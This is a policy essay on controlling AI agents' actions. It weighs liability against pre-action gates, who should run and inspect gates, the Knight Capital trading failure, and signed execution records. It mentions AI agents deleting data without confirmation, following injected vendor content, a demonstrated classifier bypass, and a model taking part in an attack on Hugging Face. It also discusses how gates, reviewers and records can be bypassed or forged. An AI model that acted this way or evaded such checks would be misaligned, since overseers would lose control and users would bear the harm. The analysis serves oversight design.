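The classifier that Anthropic trained before the models returned blocks the demonstrated bypass, whoever attempts it. The government might have ordered that correction at the start and left the models running while Anthropic worked on it. Whether this would have been wise depends on how dangerous the bypass was. Withdrawing the models blocked dangerous requests of every kind, which no classifier could do.

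The review after the order did at least produce a narrower control. Perez points out that the government and Anthropic restored access step by step, based on evidence, and that existing laws on stopping AI contain almost nothing about restoring access. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. If a finding had been published, outsiders could also have checked whether the classifier fixed the problem that justified the withdrawal.

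In the same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest. The delay applied to customers but not to OpenAI's internal tests. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI, so even a thorough review before release might not have prevented it.

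## When is checking an action beforehand worth its cost?

A rule requiring Lemkin's approval would probably have saved the Replit database and taken a few seconds of his time. But a company that checks everything its agents do also spends resources checking harmless actions, and the checks delay harmless work. Long before AI agents existed, economists studied this choice between making people pay for harm afterwards and making them take precautions first.

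### Four grounds for choosing

The standard analysis, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), compares liability, which makes whoever causes harm compensate the victim, with regulation, in which an authority prescribes precautions in advance. A law requiring action gates would be regulation. Provider inspection can support either system, because inspectors can check that a required gate works or gather evidence for a penalty. The choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether whoever causes the harm can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

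Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which makes sense if the company understands the risk better than the authority does. In Shavell's example, a man cutting down a tree in his backyard can judge whether it might hit his neighbour's garage, but no official could. For milk, it is easy to find out that pasteurisation is the right precaution, so an authority can require it. Agents create both kinds of risk. A company knows its own vendors and what a late order would cost, but anyone can tell that erasing the only copy of a database is dangerous. A regulator could therefore list a few plainly irreversible types of action and leave the other rules to companies. Such a list will have gaps. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated catalogues of risks miss harms that emerge only in use.

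The injurer's ability to pay matters because a company cannot pay more in damages than it has. An agent that manages clients' money for a small firm could lose far more than the firm is worth. Regulation avoids this problem if someone enforces the precaution before the harm occurs.

Liability does not deter a company that expects to escape it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces a harmful purchase order to five joint causes: a vendor's web page, the retrieval software that let the page in, the model that followed it, the permission that let the agent place orders, and a review cycle that let the error repeat. Nobody can divide the blame without a record connecting these causes, so a gate that keeps one makes later liability more effective. A company may also escape liability when its victims know who harmed them but have lost too little to hire a lawyer, a problem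 that Curl and Rozenshtein raise about AI harms in general.

Administrative costs favour liability over gating, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a gate has to check every action. This is the best argument against gating ordinary agent actions, since nearly all of them are harmless. How strong the argument is depends on how much the checks cost and how bad the harm would be, so assessing it requires estimates of both.

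### Why use both?

In a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows that the two usually work best together. If a company's activity causes harm, the company can expect to pay

q · min(H, W),

where q is the chance of being held liable, H is the harm, W is the most the company can pay, and "min" means the smaller of the two. With a q of 90% and a W of $80,000, a company expects to pay $9,000 for a harm of $10,000. It expects to pay $72,000 for a harm of $80,000, and also for one of $100,000. Liability therefore produces too little care, but companies that could do more harm still take more care, up to the limit of their means.

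A regulator can require care from every company, but it can't tell which ones are dangerous, so it sets one standard to suit the average. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

In Shavell's numerical example, each party could cause a harm of between $10,000 and $100,000, with every amount equally common. If regulation works alone, the best standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on precautions. When parties are also liable, the best standard depends on their means and their chance of being sued:

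| Means and chance of suit | Best standard alongside liability | Parties whose spending the standard determines |
|---|---|---|
| **$80,000 and 90%** | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| **$70,000 and 65%** | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| **$60,000 and 50%** | $86.12 | All of them |

In the first two rows, the regulator can set a lower standard because the threat of liability makes the more dangerous parties spend more than the standard requires. In the last row, liability is too weak to have this effect. Applying the model to agents would mean requiring a modest set of gates from everyone and letting liability push riskier companies to do more. The requirement should be stricter where companies have little money or victims can rarely trace the harm.

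Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion even for companies that can always pay and are always sued. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have, but it has to choose its precautions before it knows how much care the court will require. A company that is slightly unsure takes extra care to be safe, while one that is very unsure takes too little because a little more care hardly improves its chances in court.

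A required minimum level of care can correct the second error. It should be lower than the ideal level, because liability supplies some of the rest. But where companies are already too careful, a minimum makes matters worse. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering, which was new at the time, as an example of great uncertainty, and car accidents as an example of little uncertainty. Agents today are more like genetic engineering, because courts haven't yet settled how closely a company must supervise them. The argument for required gates may therefore weaken once courts have decided many such cases.

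Required precautions need not discourage useful activity. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that unpredictable courts deter companies from innovating, and that setting safety standards in advance can reduce this deterrent.

### A test for one type of action

Suppose a company is deciding whether to gate one type of action, such as payments to new recipients. Let p be the chance that an action of this type is harmful and r the share of harmful actions that the gate catches. If each harmful action does harm H, the gate prevents p · r · H of harm per action on average.

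The company pays the cost of a check, c, every time. It also pays for false blocks. A share 1 − p of the actions are harmless, the gate stops a fraction f of those, and each false block costs D in delay and extra work. The gate is worth having if

p · r · H > c + (1 − p) · f · D.

In this test, H counts only the harm that nobody can undo or compensate later, because later remedies can deal with the rest. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes criteria for automating security work and calls reversibility the most important because it "converts an error into a cost". Compensation only moves a loss to somebody else, so a company making this calculation for itself should add any compensation it would have to pay to H.

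For an illustration, take the error rates from the earlier example of a million daily actions: p = 0.0001, r = 0.9 and f = 0.01. Suppose that a check costs $0.05 and a false block costs $20. These figures are illustrative, and a real company would have to measure its own. The gate then costs

$0.05 + 0.9999 × 0.01 × $20 ≈ $0.25 per action.

| Harm that nobody can undo or compensate (H) | Harm prevented per action | Cost of the gate per action | Worth it? |
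|---|---|---|---|
| **$500** | about $0.05 | $0.25 | No |
| **about $2,800** | $0.25 | $0.25 | Break-even |
| **$1 million** | $90 | $0.25 | Yes |

False blocks account for four-fifths of the cost, so reducing them helps more than making the check cheaper. An exact rule, such as a list of approved vendors, may both reduce false blocks and be cheaper to run. If the rule costs a tenth of a cent to apply and stops one harmless action in 10,000, the break-even harm falls to about $33. Companies can therefore afford to apply exact rules to many actions that would cost too much to check with a language model.

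The best setting for a gate also depends on the size of the harm. Suppose a stricter gate catches 95% of harmful actions instead of 90%, but stops 5% of harmless ones instead of 1%. The stricter gate costs about $0.80 more per action, so it is better only if H exceeds about $160,000. A single setting for all of an agent's actions would be too strict for its emails or too lax for its largest payments.

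If people review the gate's alarms, r must account for their mistakes. Reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would reduce r to about 0.12 and raise the break-even harm to about $21,000.

Whether a gate is worth its cost also depends on what other precautions are available. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding how an agent should proceed, compares six options: act directly, verify the action, try it in a sandbox, ask the user to clarify, seek approval, or abstain. The options differ in cost and in the chance of failure that remains. A company might do better to set up automatic backups before gating deletions, because backups reduce H for every deletion, including those a gate would miss.

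Companies can also make H larger. Bocconi University's *When to Step in* summarises research by Marco Ottaviani and Abraham Wickelgren on whether regulators should approve business activities beforehand or reverse them later. A company that fears a reversal may deliberately make it expensive, for example by integrating its platforms soon after a merger. A regulator that relies on undoing agents' actions should expect some companies to make those actions hard to undo, which strengthens the case for checking first.

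### Why a company may refuse a worthwhile gate

The test adds up costs and harms no matter who bears them. A company that cares only about its own money will replace H with q · min(H, W), the amount it expects to pay.

Suppose that a start-up has $20,000, expects to be held liable for one harm in ten, and runs an agent that could do $1 million of damage. If the damage occurs, the start-up expects to pay 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,000. The gate reduces its expected liability by 0.0001 × 0.9 × $2,000 = $0.18 per action but costs $0.25. The start-up therefore saves seven cents per action by leaving out the gate, which would have prevented an average of $90 of harm to others per action.

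The result is the same if the possible damage is $10 million, because the start-up still has only $20,000 to lose. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes this point about disasters so large that paying compensation would bankrupt the AI company responsible. Beyond that size, the company has no financial reason to avoid causing even more harm.

Larger penalties solve only part of the problem. If a company pays for one harm in ten, a court could multiply the damages by ten so that the average payment equals the harm. But the start-up can't pay even the ordinary damages, so multiplying them wouldn't make it pay more.

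Compulsory insurance is more promising, because premiums make a company pay for its expected harm in advance and in instalments. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence from environmental law that companies are less careful when they could not pay for the damage, and that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. But the premium has to reflect the company's precautions. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write that cyber insurers mostly set premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, because they learn too little about its security from their questionnaires. As a result, a company that improved its defences often paid no less. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to find many AI risks even harder to assess.

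Insurance may not be available. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover. Until insurers can measure the risk, a required gate is more dependable than insurance for protecting people from a company that could not compensate them for harm.

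### Where the test can go wrong

Companies rarely know p. Schwarcz and Wolff note that many AI incidents go unreported, and that past incidents may be a poor guide because the systems change so quickly. A company can instead calculate the break-even rate, the value of p above which the gate is worth its cost. With the illustrative costs and an H of $1 million, that rate is about one in 3.6 million. Even after n actions without harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n, so the company would need about 11 million harmless actions to conclude that the gate wasn't worth its cost. It would have to start counting again after a major change to the model. For an H of $500, the break-even rate is about one in 1,800, so roughly 5,400 harmless actions would be enough.

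The agent's own caution can't replace this evidence. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, describes a task that began with archiving one file and grew into permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash, an older Google model, deleted everything without asking for confirmation.

#### Many copies, one mistake

The test considers one action at a time, but thousands of agents may share the same fault. Suppose 1,000 companies use agents built on one model, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of losing $500,000. If the failures are independent, a provider with $20 million can expect about one a year and can compensate the victim. If all the failures come from a shared fault, nothing happens in most years, but eventually all 1,000 companies lose $500,000 at once. The average annual loss is the same, but the provider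 can pay only 4% of the $500 million. Since H includes only uncompensated harm, it rises from almost nothing to about $480,000 per company. CSIS compares such losses to those from terrorism or a pandemic, which ordinary insurance cannot spread.

The gate may also share the fault if it uses the agent's own model as its judge. A fall in r from 0.9 to 0.1 would raise the break-even harm from about $2,800 to $25,000. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore considers whether the check is independent of the model that acts, and rates fixed rules and formal proofs highest.

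An action with a low average loss can still carry a small chance of ruin. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate that requires a low expected loss and separately caps the probability of a large loss. A company could add such a cap to the cost test for any fault its agents might share.

#### Small harms that add up

Suppose that one message in 100 reveals a minor personal detail, doing $5 of irreversible harm. With the same r, c, f and D, the gate would prevent less than $0.05 of harm per message and cost about $0.25. Over ten million messages, the harm would reach $500,000, but gating them all would cost about $2.5 million. The gate rightly fails the test, but the company or an inspector could still examine a sample of messages, find the cause and correct it for all later ones.

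The test fails when harms compound, as when ten individually harmless facts together reveal a secret. The tenth disclosure then does far more harm than the first, so using a single H for every message is misleading. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, offers a way to handle this. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how irreversible it is, and software keeps a running total. When the total reaches a set limit, the agent must stop until a person authorises it to continue. One human decision then covers many actions, which keeps the amount of reviewing manageable. The scores involve guesswork, though, and a careless scale would rate some serious actions as trivial and let them through.

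*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an irreversible step limits the corrections available later, so the harm from that step includes its later consequences. A company should therefore estimate H over the rest of the task, especially for actions near the beginning.

#### Delay

A false block costs $20 only if the work can wait. Suppose an agent defending a network tries to disconnect an attacker, and wrongly blocking the agent would cost $50,000. With the other figures unchanged, the gate would cost about $500 per action and pay for itself only if H exceeded about $5.6 million. If a person cannot review each action in time, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the company two choices: let the agent act within preset limits, or not automate the task.

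#### Relaxing other precautions

A company with a gate may test its agents less or give them broader permissions. If the gate catches 90% of harmful actions but the agents then propose ten times as many, as much harm gets through as before. In general, a gate that catches a fraction r of harmful actions loses its benefit once harmful proposals increase by a factor of 1/(1 − r).

A company that is required to gate its agent's actions may be tempted to cut other precautions. The models of Shavell and of Kolstad and colleagues leave this out because they treat care as a single quantity, which a required minimum can only increase. Keeping the company liable even when it has the required gate reduces the temptation. This would not be new, since both papers note that obeying a safety regulation does not generally protect a company from lawsuits. An inspector can also check how many harmful actions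 the gate has stopped. If that number rises faster than the agent's workload, the company may be relying on the gate to make up for a worse agent.

### Which instrument suits which action

Companies should stay liable for all of these actions. The table shows what else to rely on.

| Type of action | Main instrument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Large payments to new recipients, or release of confidential data** | Action gate, with a person's approval in doubtful cases | H is high and later remedies may fail |
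| **Actions that an exact rule can judge, such as orders from unapproved vendors** | Automatic gate | The check costs little and makes few errors |
| **Edits, bookings and small purchases that somebody can reverse** | Logs, reversal and compensation | H is low, so false blocks would cost more than the gate saved |
| **Numerous actions that each do slight harm** | Inspection of samples, or a running limit if the harms compound | Checking each action costs too much, and victims rarely sue |
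| **Choices that call for judgment, such as ranking suppliers** | Inspection across many cases | A single choice seldom shows whether the agent is biased |
| **Urgent defensive actions, such as disconnecting an attacker** | Limits set in advance, and review afterwards | A person cannot decide in time, and a false block is expensive |
| **Actions whose harm nobody could repair or pay for, and which no gate can judge reliably** | Withholding the tool from the agent | Even a rare miss would cost too much |

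## Who should run the gate, and who should check it?

Once a company or legislature decides that an action needs a gate, somebody has to write the rules, run the software and decide who may override a refusal. The model provider, the deployer, an independent registry or other intermediary, and the state could each do these jobs, but they know different things about the action. Suppose an agent at an insurance company is about to send a claimant's medical file to an outside law firm. If the agent has picked the wrong firm, the insurer cannot undo the disclosure.

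### The model provider

The provider knows the model best. The provider's tests may have shown that the model becomes unreliable late in long tasks, which the insurer might otherwise learn only from an accident. The provider can also build one check for all its customers, including small firms that could not build their own, and it may notice the same attack on many of them at once.

But the provider does not know whether this law firm may have this file. According to Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, that depends on whether the insurer has approved the firm, whether the agent is using a company or personal account, and whether anyone authorised the transfer for this particular case. The provider has none of these facts unless the insurer supplies them. Wang calls provider control "authority without consequence" because the insurer would have to answer for the mistake.

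The provider knows even less when a company combines several models. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) argue that oversight should shift to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents, models and tools, because interactions between agents create new risks. If one provider's model reads the medical file and another's writes the email, neither provider may have a record of the whole transfer. The company that builds or uses the agent usually controls the orchestration layer, so this argument favours having that company run the gate rather than the model provider.

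Provider-run gates would also give a few companies more power. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, warns that heavy reliance on a few model providers already worsens imbalances between companies and can introduce failures. If the provider owned the gate, a customer that changed models would also have to replace its gate.

### The deployer

Wang would give the deployer the final say over individual actions. The insurer, as the deployer, knows the law firm, has its own procedure for approving transfers, and can keep the same gate when it changes models. Providers would still decide whether to release a dangerous capability. Where an action raises both kinds of concern, the deployer and the provider would both have to agree. Neither could overrule the other's objection, whether that is the provider's ban on helping with biological weapons or the insurer's refusal to send a file.

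Wang rates the two arrangements on six criteria and prefers the deployer on five. The provider rates higher only on early knowledge of dangerous capabilities. These ratings are Wang's own judgement, and some criteria, such as sensitivity to local context, favour the deployer almost by definition. Wang, who works at Ond Holdings, recommends a design called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, which attaches the approval and the evidence to each action. Wang acknowledges being closer to this design than to its rivals, which could bias the comparison.

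The point about local knowledge holds regardless of the design. Wang's other main argument, that whoever bears the consequences should decide, is weaker. The insurer and the claimant would both bear some of the consequences of a leak, but the claimant has no say in how the gate works. The insurer may also save money by checking too little, as the start-up in the previous section did. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Giving them more control would correct that mismatch, but so would making providers share the accountability.

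Lack of skill can do as much damage as a wish to save money. According to Reed and colleagues, the firms that adapt a model for a particular use are often smaller and less technically capable than the model's developer. An insurer that buys its agent and its gate from such a firm may not be able to tell whether either works.

### A registry or another intermediary

The law firm that receives the file cannot examine the insurer's gate. Blycha and colleagues argue that a deployer's own controls can limit what an agent can reach but cannot establish the legal authority under which it acts. They propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which an independent registry would tie each agent to an identified person or company.

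Under AULA, each registered agent would have contracts that software can evaluate. Before the insurer's agent sent the file, the system would check the transfer against those contracts and against the legislation, regulations and court decisions in force at the time. If the insurer or another authorised party had revoked the agent's authority, the transfer would fail. The law firm could also look up who was responsible for the agent before accepting anything from it.

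This would give companies that do not trust each other the same check, which neither a provider nor a deployer can easily offer. However, evaluating the law is much harder than looking up a registration. A rule that bars transfers to unapproved firms is simple to test, but privacy law often depends on whether a disclosure was necessary. To decide that, AULA would need a judge of meaning that can make mistakes.

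A registry also needs wide adoption. If only one agent in 20 is registered, a bank that turns away unregistered agents loses most of its agent business. The bank therefore has reason to admit them, which leaves their owners little reason to register. Blycha and colleagues consider making registration a condition of taking part in the economy, which would break this deadlock but requires legislation. They list participants outside the framework as one of AULA's limits, and say that governing the registry and testing the whole design remain open questions.

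*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a broader proposal called ETHOS, a global registry that would also classify agents by risk and require insurance. A worldwide registry would make it harder for owners to avoid the rules by registering agents abroad, but it would need even wider agreement.

Intermediaries such as banks, email services and cloud companies already have the adoption a gate needs, because agents' requests go through them. They have limited knowledge of the task, but they can refuse a request that exceeds a fixed limit or comes from an agent with no identified owner.

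### The state

A public authority has no commercial interest in letting a profitable action proceed. It can impose the same rule on every company without anyone's consent, including companies that could never compensate their victims. These are strong reasons to want a state-run gate for a few actions that could cause a catastrophe.

The number of ordinary actions is a reason not to have the state gate them. Suppose there are 1,000 companies, and each company's agents take a million actions a day. A state gate would have to decide almost 12,000 cases a second. If it stopped 1% of harmless actions, it would block about ten million every day, and an outage could halt the agents of all 1,000 companies.

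The state would also learn a great deal about people's lives. Ansari notes that monitoring individual uses of a model affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring model training. A gate that examined the medical file would give the government a record of the claim, the claimant and the lawyer. A government that could refuse any agent's message or payment could also do so to harm a newspaper or an opposition party, and this power would grow as people left more of their affairs to agents.

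A legislature can avoid much of this by setting rules for gates that other organisations run. Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" system in which the authorisation a task needs depends on its operational risk. They also want a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. An agent might then book a meeting alone but need approval to sign a supply contract, and the law might forbid it from making a will for anyone.

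### How American stock markets divide the work

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises stock markets, has used this kind of arrangement since 2011. Its Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. The SEC sets this requirement and inspects brokers' compliance, but it does not approve the orders itself.

Brokers are the firms with direct access to an exchange. By 2010, some let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier. With "naked" access, nobody filtered these orders first, so a broker could be legally responsible for trades it didn't know about. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives an example in which a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody detects the problem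 for two minutes, the program places 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule requires controls reasonably designed to do the following before an order enters the market:

- Stop orders that would exceed a credit or capital limit set in advance.
- Stop orders that appear to be mistakes, because of their price or size or because they duplicate others.
- Stop orders in securities that the broker or customer may not trade.
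- Keep unauthorised people and accounts out of the trading system.

The broker's surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades, so the rule combines a gate with monitoring afterwards.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may buy the software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer, and only the broker's own staff may adjust the limits. The SEC reasoned that a customer in charge of the controls would be policing itself.

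An order may pass through several brokers, and some feared that each would have to repeat the same checks. The SEC made the broker with market access responsible for them. That broker may assign certain checks by written contract to another registered broker that knows the final customer better. For instance, the broker with access may receive only the combined orders of many investors, while an investor's own broker knows which shares that investor is barred from trading. The broker with access remains responsible for the whole system.

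This is a useful model for the dispute between providers and deployers. A law could make one company responsible for an agent's gate and let it assign particular checks to whoever has the information they require. For example, the insurer could rely on the provider to detect manipulation of the model and keep the list of approved law firms itself. If the provider's check failed, the insurer could not use the contract to avoid responsibility.

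### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, had to comply with most of the rule from July 2011. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened a year later.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped this code once an order was complete, and did not retest the code. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

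When the market opened on August 1, some orders activated the old code on the eighth server, which sent orders without stopping. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced more than four million trades in 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss nearly bankrupted the firm.

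Knight's gates were in the wrong place. Several systems checked orders before they reached the router, when nothing was yet wrong with the 212 orders, but no control compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. Staff had to watch the main risk monitor, which sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits.

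Staff had other chances to prevent or limit the loss. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too.

A company could repeat Knight's mistake by checking an agent's task but not its tool calls. Suppose a manager approves the task "refund everyone affected by Tuesday's outage", and a fault makes the agent issue each refund 50 times. A gate that checks only the task would miss this. The company needs to compare the number and total of the refunds with what the manager approved, after the last component that can multiply or alter the actions.

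The case also weakens Wang's argument about consequences. Knight bore the $460 million loss itself, so it had a strong financial reason to build a working gate, but it did not. A single failure cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that a company's self-interest is not a sufficient safeguard.

Knight's internal reviews failed too. They mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It corrected that fault but did not broadly examine whether its controls could stop other erroneous orders.

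In October 2013, more than 14 months after the incident, the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so Knight probably learned little more from it. The published findings were more useful to other brokers because they explained where the SEC expected the controls to be.

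Knight's case shows that a legal duty to have a gate needs inspectors who look for missing checks as well as test the existing ones. It does not show that the rule is useless, since Knight had broken it, and the losses that other brokers avoided by following it do not appear in any enforcement order.

### Orders and agent actions

The Market Access Rule is easier to apply to stock orders than a similar rule would be to agents.

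| | Stock order | Agent action |
|---|---|---|
| **Content** | A few fixed fields, such as the share, quantity and price | Anything from a payment with fixed fields to an email or a computer program |
| **Standard for spotting a mistake** | The current market price, and the usual trading volume | Often none |
| **Way in** | Markets that accept orders under a broker's identifier | Many services, some of which accept any valid credential |
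| **Responsible company** | The broker whose identifier the order carries | Often unclear when several companies supply the agent |

The first two differences concern what a gate can check. A broker's software can reject an order at ten times the market price, but there is no similar benchmark for an email to a law firm. The precedent therefore applies best to payments, purchases and other actions with fixed fields. For emails and programs, a regulator could still require a gate and inspect it, but could not expect one set of numerical limits to suit every company.

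The other two differences concern who must have a gate. The SEC can place the duty on brokers because an order needs a broker's identifier to enter the market. Agents have no equivalent point of entry, which is the best argument for a registry like AULA. If banks and other services accepted only agents with an identified owner, a regulator would know whose gate to inspect.

Brokers make mistakes in checking even standardised orders. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* guidance lists failings that the industry body's examiners have found at American brokers. Some brokers set limits too high for their business or exempted certain types of order from the checks. Others relied on a vendor's controls without understanding how they worked, or let an exchange set their limits. Companies that buy a ready-made gate for their agents could easily make the same mistakes.

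### How to inspect a gate

An inspector can start by testing the gate with actions it should stop. If a rule has a fixed limit, the most useful tests are close to it. For example, if purchases above €5,000 need approval, the inspector could have the agent's software propose orders for €4,999 and €5,001. It could then propose two €3,000 orders from the same vendor, to check whether splitting a purchase avoids the rule. The orders should go to a vendor account the inspector controls, so nothing is lost if the gate lets them through. They should also go through every route to the payment system, because testing only the main route would have missed the fault at Knight.

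A gate that relies on judgment needs many more tests. If it stops all 300 harmful actions in a varied test set, it probably misses fewer than 1% of actions of that kind. The company should not know the test cases in advance, or it might adjust the gate to catch those cases and few others.

The inspector can also review a sample of past decisions, though this works much better for finding false blocks than misses. In the earlier example of a million daily actions, the gate flagged 10,089 and allowed 989,911, of which ten were harmful. A random sample of 1,000 allowed actions would contain on average 0.01 harmful ones, so the inspector would almost certainly find none. A sample of 1,000 flagged actions would contain about nine harmful ones and 991 false blocks, enough to show which rules cause the most unnecessary work. To find misses, the inspector has to send test actions or concentrate the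 review on the riskiest types of action.

Override rates are as ambiguous as the approval rates for Claude Code. In the same example, a perfect reviewer would release 99.1% of the flagged actions, almost as many as a reviewer who released everything unread. The inspector therefore also needs to read the reasons for the releases. FINRA recommends that brokers record why they released an order and that a separate supervisor review whether the reasons were appropriate.

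Changes to the limits need the same attention. A company might raise an agent's spending limit for one busy afternoon and forget to lower it. FINRA has found that some brokers lacked adequate procedures for approving temporary changes to limits, recording the reasons and restoring the old limit. An inspector would miss this weakness by testing the gate on a quiet day but would see it in a dated history of the limits.

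Finally, the findings have to lead to changes in the rules. If an inspector discovers that agents at one company avoid an approval limit by splitting purchases, the regulator can add split purchases to the tests for every other company. The company itself should check whether its other limits have the same weakness, which Knight failed to do after its loss in 2011. The inspector should then repeat the test on the revised gate. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that the company should not choose or pay the inspector.

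### Signed execution records

All of these checks except the planted tests depend on the company's records, which the company might alter. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, propose records that software can verify. They work at AlphaBitCore, the company that built the prototype. In their design, four components have separate jobs:

1. The planner, usually a language model, proposes an action under a contract that states what the agent may do and for how long.
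2. The gateway allows or denies the action and signs its decision with a digital key.
3. The effector, the only component with credentials to change anything, sends an event to the recorder and waits for confirmation before it carries out an allowed action.
4. The recorder signs the event and adds a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that altering an old event breaks the chain.

A validator then checks the record to confirm that a valid contract authorised the run, that the gateway allowed every action with an effect, and that nothing took effect after a denial. It also checks that the chain of events is intact and that the recorded inputs and software versions match what the system declared. If every check passes, the system can issue a signed certificate.

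The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run. A very short task took 66% longer, but a batch of 50 parallel tasks took only 4% longer. The validator rejected every record in which the researchers had bypassed the gateway or altered the events, across 10,000 trials of each attack. Rhodes and Kang say these results confirm that the mechanism works but not that it is secure, since the attacks did not include stolen or forged keys. The prototype also ran on only one computer.

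They also prove a limit on the chance that an attacker could produce a valid record that hides a violation. If the signatures and fingerprints are secure, this chance is at most a negligible amount plus

ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃,

where ε₁ is the chance that an action takes effect without entering the record, ε₂ is the chance that the agent used an input nobody declared, and ε₃ is the chance of a fault in the recorder's clock. These depend on how the company runs the system, so better cryptography would not reduce them. A leaked credential, for example, could let the agent act without the effector and leave nothing for the validator to find.

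The proof assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway's or the recorder's key. This is reasonable when the threat is an outside attacker, but much less so when an inspector suspects the company, because a company that holds both keys can sign a false history. One remedy is to have an independent organisation run the recorder. Another is to send the latest fingerprint to the regulator every hour, so that the company cannot rewrite earlier events without detection.

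Even a genuine certificate proves only that the agent stayed within its contract. Rhodes and Kang state that if the contract permits harmful actions, a harmful run will receive a valid certificate. The certificate also doesn't show that the gate's information was true or that nobody manipulated the agent. If the insurer's list of approved law firms included a fraudulent one, the gate could check the list, allow the transfer and keep an accurate record of the leak.

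Knight's systems could likewise have produced valid certificates for the checks on all 212 orders, because those checks ran before the orders reached the router. An inspector should therefore use signed records to establish what the gate did, and planted tests to check whether it was the right gate in the right place.

### Operators who do not cooperate

Inspection works best when the company provides real records and runs the same gate after the inspector leaves. The 20 mechanisms that Ansari surveyed depend heavily on this kind of cooperation. The table groups them by whether they monitor a model, verify what the monitoring shows, or enforce a limit.

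| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commercial technology in use** | Usage counts; reasoning and cache counts; records of the region that served a request; account identity and request tracing | Signed tool calls and agent records; reports of capability tests; records of sources; readable model reasoning | Licensing and access control; output filters; regional restrictions; rate limits; rules for agent actions; tool authorisation and sandboxes; off-switches |
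| **Two to three years away** | Logs of which parts of a model each request activates | Proof from secure hardware of which model ran | None |
| **Five to ten years away** | None | Mathematical proofs of a model's computation; hardware certificates for each output | None |
| **Speculative** | Energy use per request | None | None |

Commercial technology already exists for all seven enforcement mechanisms, but for only four of the seven verification mechanisms. Companies can therefore buy a gate more easily than they can prove to a sceptical outsider that it is running on the model they claim to use.

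Ansari also rated each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user, and someone who retrains or adapts the model. The ratings add up to 154 cases in which a mechanism is relevant to an adversary, and Ansari considered the mechanism adequate in only 38 of them, about a quarter. Rules for agent actions, the closest match to an action gate, were adequate in two cases, partly adequate in four and inadequate in three.

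The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and rating the other two one step less ready. This is fair support for the readiness ratings, but the second person did not rate how well the mechanisms hold up against adversaries.

No mechanism was adequate against a highly capable deployer with a state's resources. Such a deployer could lie about which model it was running or subvert the hardware that is supposed to prove it. This is a further objection to a state-run gate, because outsiders would have few ways to verify that a government applied the gate to its own agents. For the same reason, two governments could not rely on these mechanisms alone to verify an agreement about AI agents.

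Someone who retrains a model can remove the safeguards inside it, but Ansari notes that controls outside the model can survive. A bank's payment limit, for example, applies no matter how the customer has altered the agent. This is a reason to put gates outside the model, provided the adversary does not run them.

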